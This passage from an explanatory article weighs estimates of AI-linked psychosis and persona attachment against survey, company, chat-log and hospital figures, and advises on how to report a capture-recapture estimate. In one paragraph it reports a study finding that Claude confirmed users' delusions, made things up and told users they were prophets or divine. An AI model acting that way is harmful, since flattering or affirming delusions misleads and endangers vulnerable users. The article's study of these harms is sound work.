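Only the strict rate, which gives 8,000 cases a year among 800 million users, fits Lopez's range, but it excludes most of the people she was counting. One of Alexander's examples of an odd new belief is that the AI had "awoken" and was really talking to the user. Someone who believes this belongs in the group of 16, which the strict rate leaves out. Alexander also set aside people who treated an AI as a romantic partner, many of whom would be persona posters if they posted.

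The survey is more useful for testing the figure of a million. If 1 in 800 of the respondents' contacts had been affected, that would be about 780 people, but respondents reported 77 cases of any kind. Even if only half of the contacts used ChatGPT, the expected number would be about 390. It is therefore hard to believe that personas had changed a million people in ways their friends would call psychotic. The survey doesn't rule out a million people who talk to a persona and otherwise carry on as before, since Alexander didn't ask about them.

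People do keep unusual beliefs to themselves. Alexander describes a relative, a successful retired businessman, who has an alternative theory of evolution but never mentions it unless someone brings it up.

The wording of the question also matters a lot. CIP's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* found that 13.7% of respondents had seen "reality-distorting effects" from AI in a close friend or partner. That is eight times Alexander's 1.7%, even though CIP asked about a smaller circle of people. The two surveys had different respondents, but much of the gap is probably because "reality-distorting" sounds much milder than "psychosis".

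### Figures from companies and hospitals

AI companies can see conversations that nobody posts. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported 800 million weekly users. Together, these figures imply about 560,000 people with such signs each week, far more than the "thousands" in some press reports.

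Many of these people would have been ill even without ChatGPT. Psychotic disorders begin in very roughly 27 of every 100,000 people each year, so 800 million people who had never used a chatbot would have more than 200,000 new cases a year. OpenAI also warns that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect such rare conversations. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, the true figure would be closer to 160,000 than 560,000. The estimate dates from more than two months after GPT-5 began to replace GPT-4o, so it doesn't show what was happening in the spring.

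OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment gets less attention but is probably more relevant here. It found that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. But people can depend on ChatGPT without naming it or treating it as an individual, and those who do have a persona may not be unusually attached to it. The figure shows that a million people could realistically have some strong tie to a chatbot, but not that they have personas.

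The largest later study of chat logs is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. It found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, typically because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. Some of these conversations contained language close to that of spiral personas. Claude told users that they were prophets, divine or spiritually awakened, though the supposed awakening was the user's, not the AI's.

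The 0.076% is a share of conversations, about 1,140 in the sample, which could come from 1,140 people with one each or 114 people with ten each. The choice of unit can change the percentage a lot. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its users but only 0.01% of messages.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed each conversation by itself to protect users' privacy. That makes it almost impossible to identify a persona, which by definition lasts beyond one conversation. A company could make a better estimate by counting users whose saved memories or custom instructions describe a named character they treat as real, though this would include people who never post. No company appears to have published such a count.

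Hospital records provide another count. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. According to Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026), the researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and read the notes of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. They judged that a chatbot had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 patients, or 0.013%. In 18 of the 28, it had amplified existing distorted thinking, and only three had no symptoms before a chatbot set them off. Lee points out that chatbot use enters the record only if someone asks about it, so the true number may be higher.

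### Why matching numbers prove little

Several of these rates look alike:

| Rate | Share of what | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 8,000 | Survey respondents' friends, relatives and co-workers | About a year |
| 1 in 7,700 | Patients in mental health care at Vanderbilt | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| 0.07% | ChatGPT users | One week |
| 0.076% | Claude conversations | Eight days |

The first two rates are almost identical. If both studies had measured the same thing accurately, the Vanderbilt rate would be much higher, because psychosis should be far more common among psychiatric patients than among a blog reader's friends. More likely, doctors recorded few of their patients' cases, or readers defined psychosis more loosely. The other two rates agree only if users and conversations are treated as the same unit.

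A match between a psychosis rate and a count of persona posters is weaker still, because the two groups could be the same size without having a single member in common. The relationship between them depends on two shares that nobody has measured well:

people with personas = psychosis cases × share of those cases with a persona ÷ share of people with personas who are psychotic

Suppose there are 8,000 cases of AI psychosis and half of them involve a persona, which makes 4,000 people with both. If half of all people with personas are psychotic, there are 8,000 people with personas, the same as the number of psychosis cases. If one in 20 is psychotic, there are 80,000. Lopez's essay describes the psychosis cases as the tip of an iceberg. If she is right, there should be many more people with personas than psychosis cases, so equal totals should worry her.

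An estimate can also easily match an outside figure by accident. Applied to 800 million users, the outside figures range from 8,000 to 1.2 million, so most guesses will be near one of them. Two estimates can support each other if they measure the same group over the same period and have different weaknesses. For example, a survey that asked respondents how many people they knew who posted personas on Reddit would give real support to a capture-recapture estimate of that group.

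### Reporting the estimate

A report should first give the number of accounts that coders confirmed, since it's the only part that doesn't depend on a model. It should then give the estimate as a range, because a single figure such as 1,978 looks far more exact than it is. Averaging the ends of a wide range is no better, because the midpoint of 10,000 and 500,000 is 255,000, and no evidence supports that number.

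An estimate needs a full description of its population, including the platform, the language, whether the count covers all personas or only spiral ones, and whether it covers only people who post. It also needs the period of the posts, the date of the search, and the date of any user total in the calculation. For example, Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* gives a total of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Applying OpenAI's 0.07% rate to 900 million instead of 800 million adds 70,000 people, although nobody has measured the rate again.

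For each assumption, the researcher should say whether the estimate would be too high or too low if the assumption were wrong. "The searches may not have been independent" is less helpful than "both searches favored heavy posters, so the true number is probably higher".

For the running example, assuming that both searches covered the same five months, a good report might read:

Coders confirmed 640 Reddit accounts that posted in English for their own AI persona between April 1 and August 31, 2025. Allowing for missed and duplicate accounts gives an estimate of 1,400 to 2,200 people. The true number is probably higher, because both searches favored heavy posters. The estimate excludes people who posted only on other platforms or never posted.

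The lower end of the estimate combines the bottom of the capture-recapture range with the most merging of duplicate accounts, and the upper end combines the top of that range with the least merging.

Any total for affected people should go in a separate sentence that states the assumption behind it: "If between 1% and 50% of affected people post, 2,800 to 220,000 people were affected, but this study did not measure that share." A range that wide is of little use to most readers, and it may be better to leave it out than to risk 220,000 appearing in a headline.

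Journalists will shorten whatever the researcher writes, as happened when Lopez's rough upper guess was reported as 10,000 recorded cases. The researcher can prepare by supplying a short version that is still true, such as "roughly 2,000 people posted AI personas on Reddit over five months in 2025".
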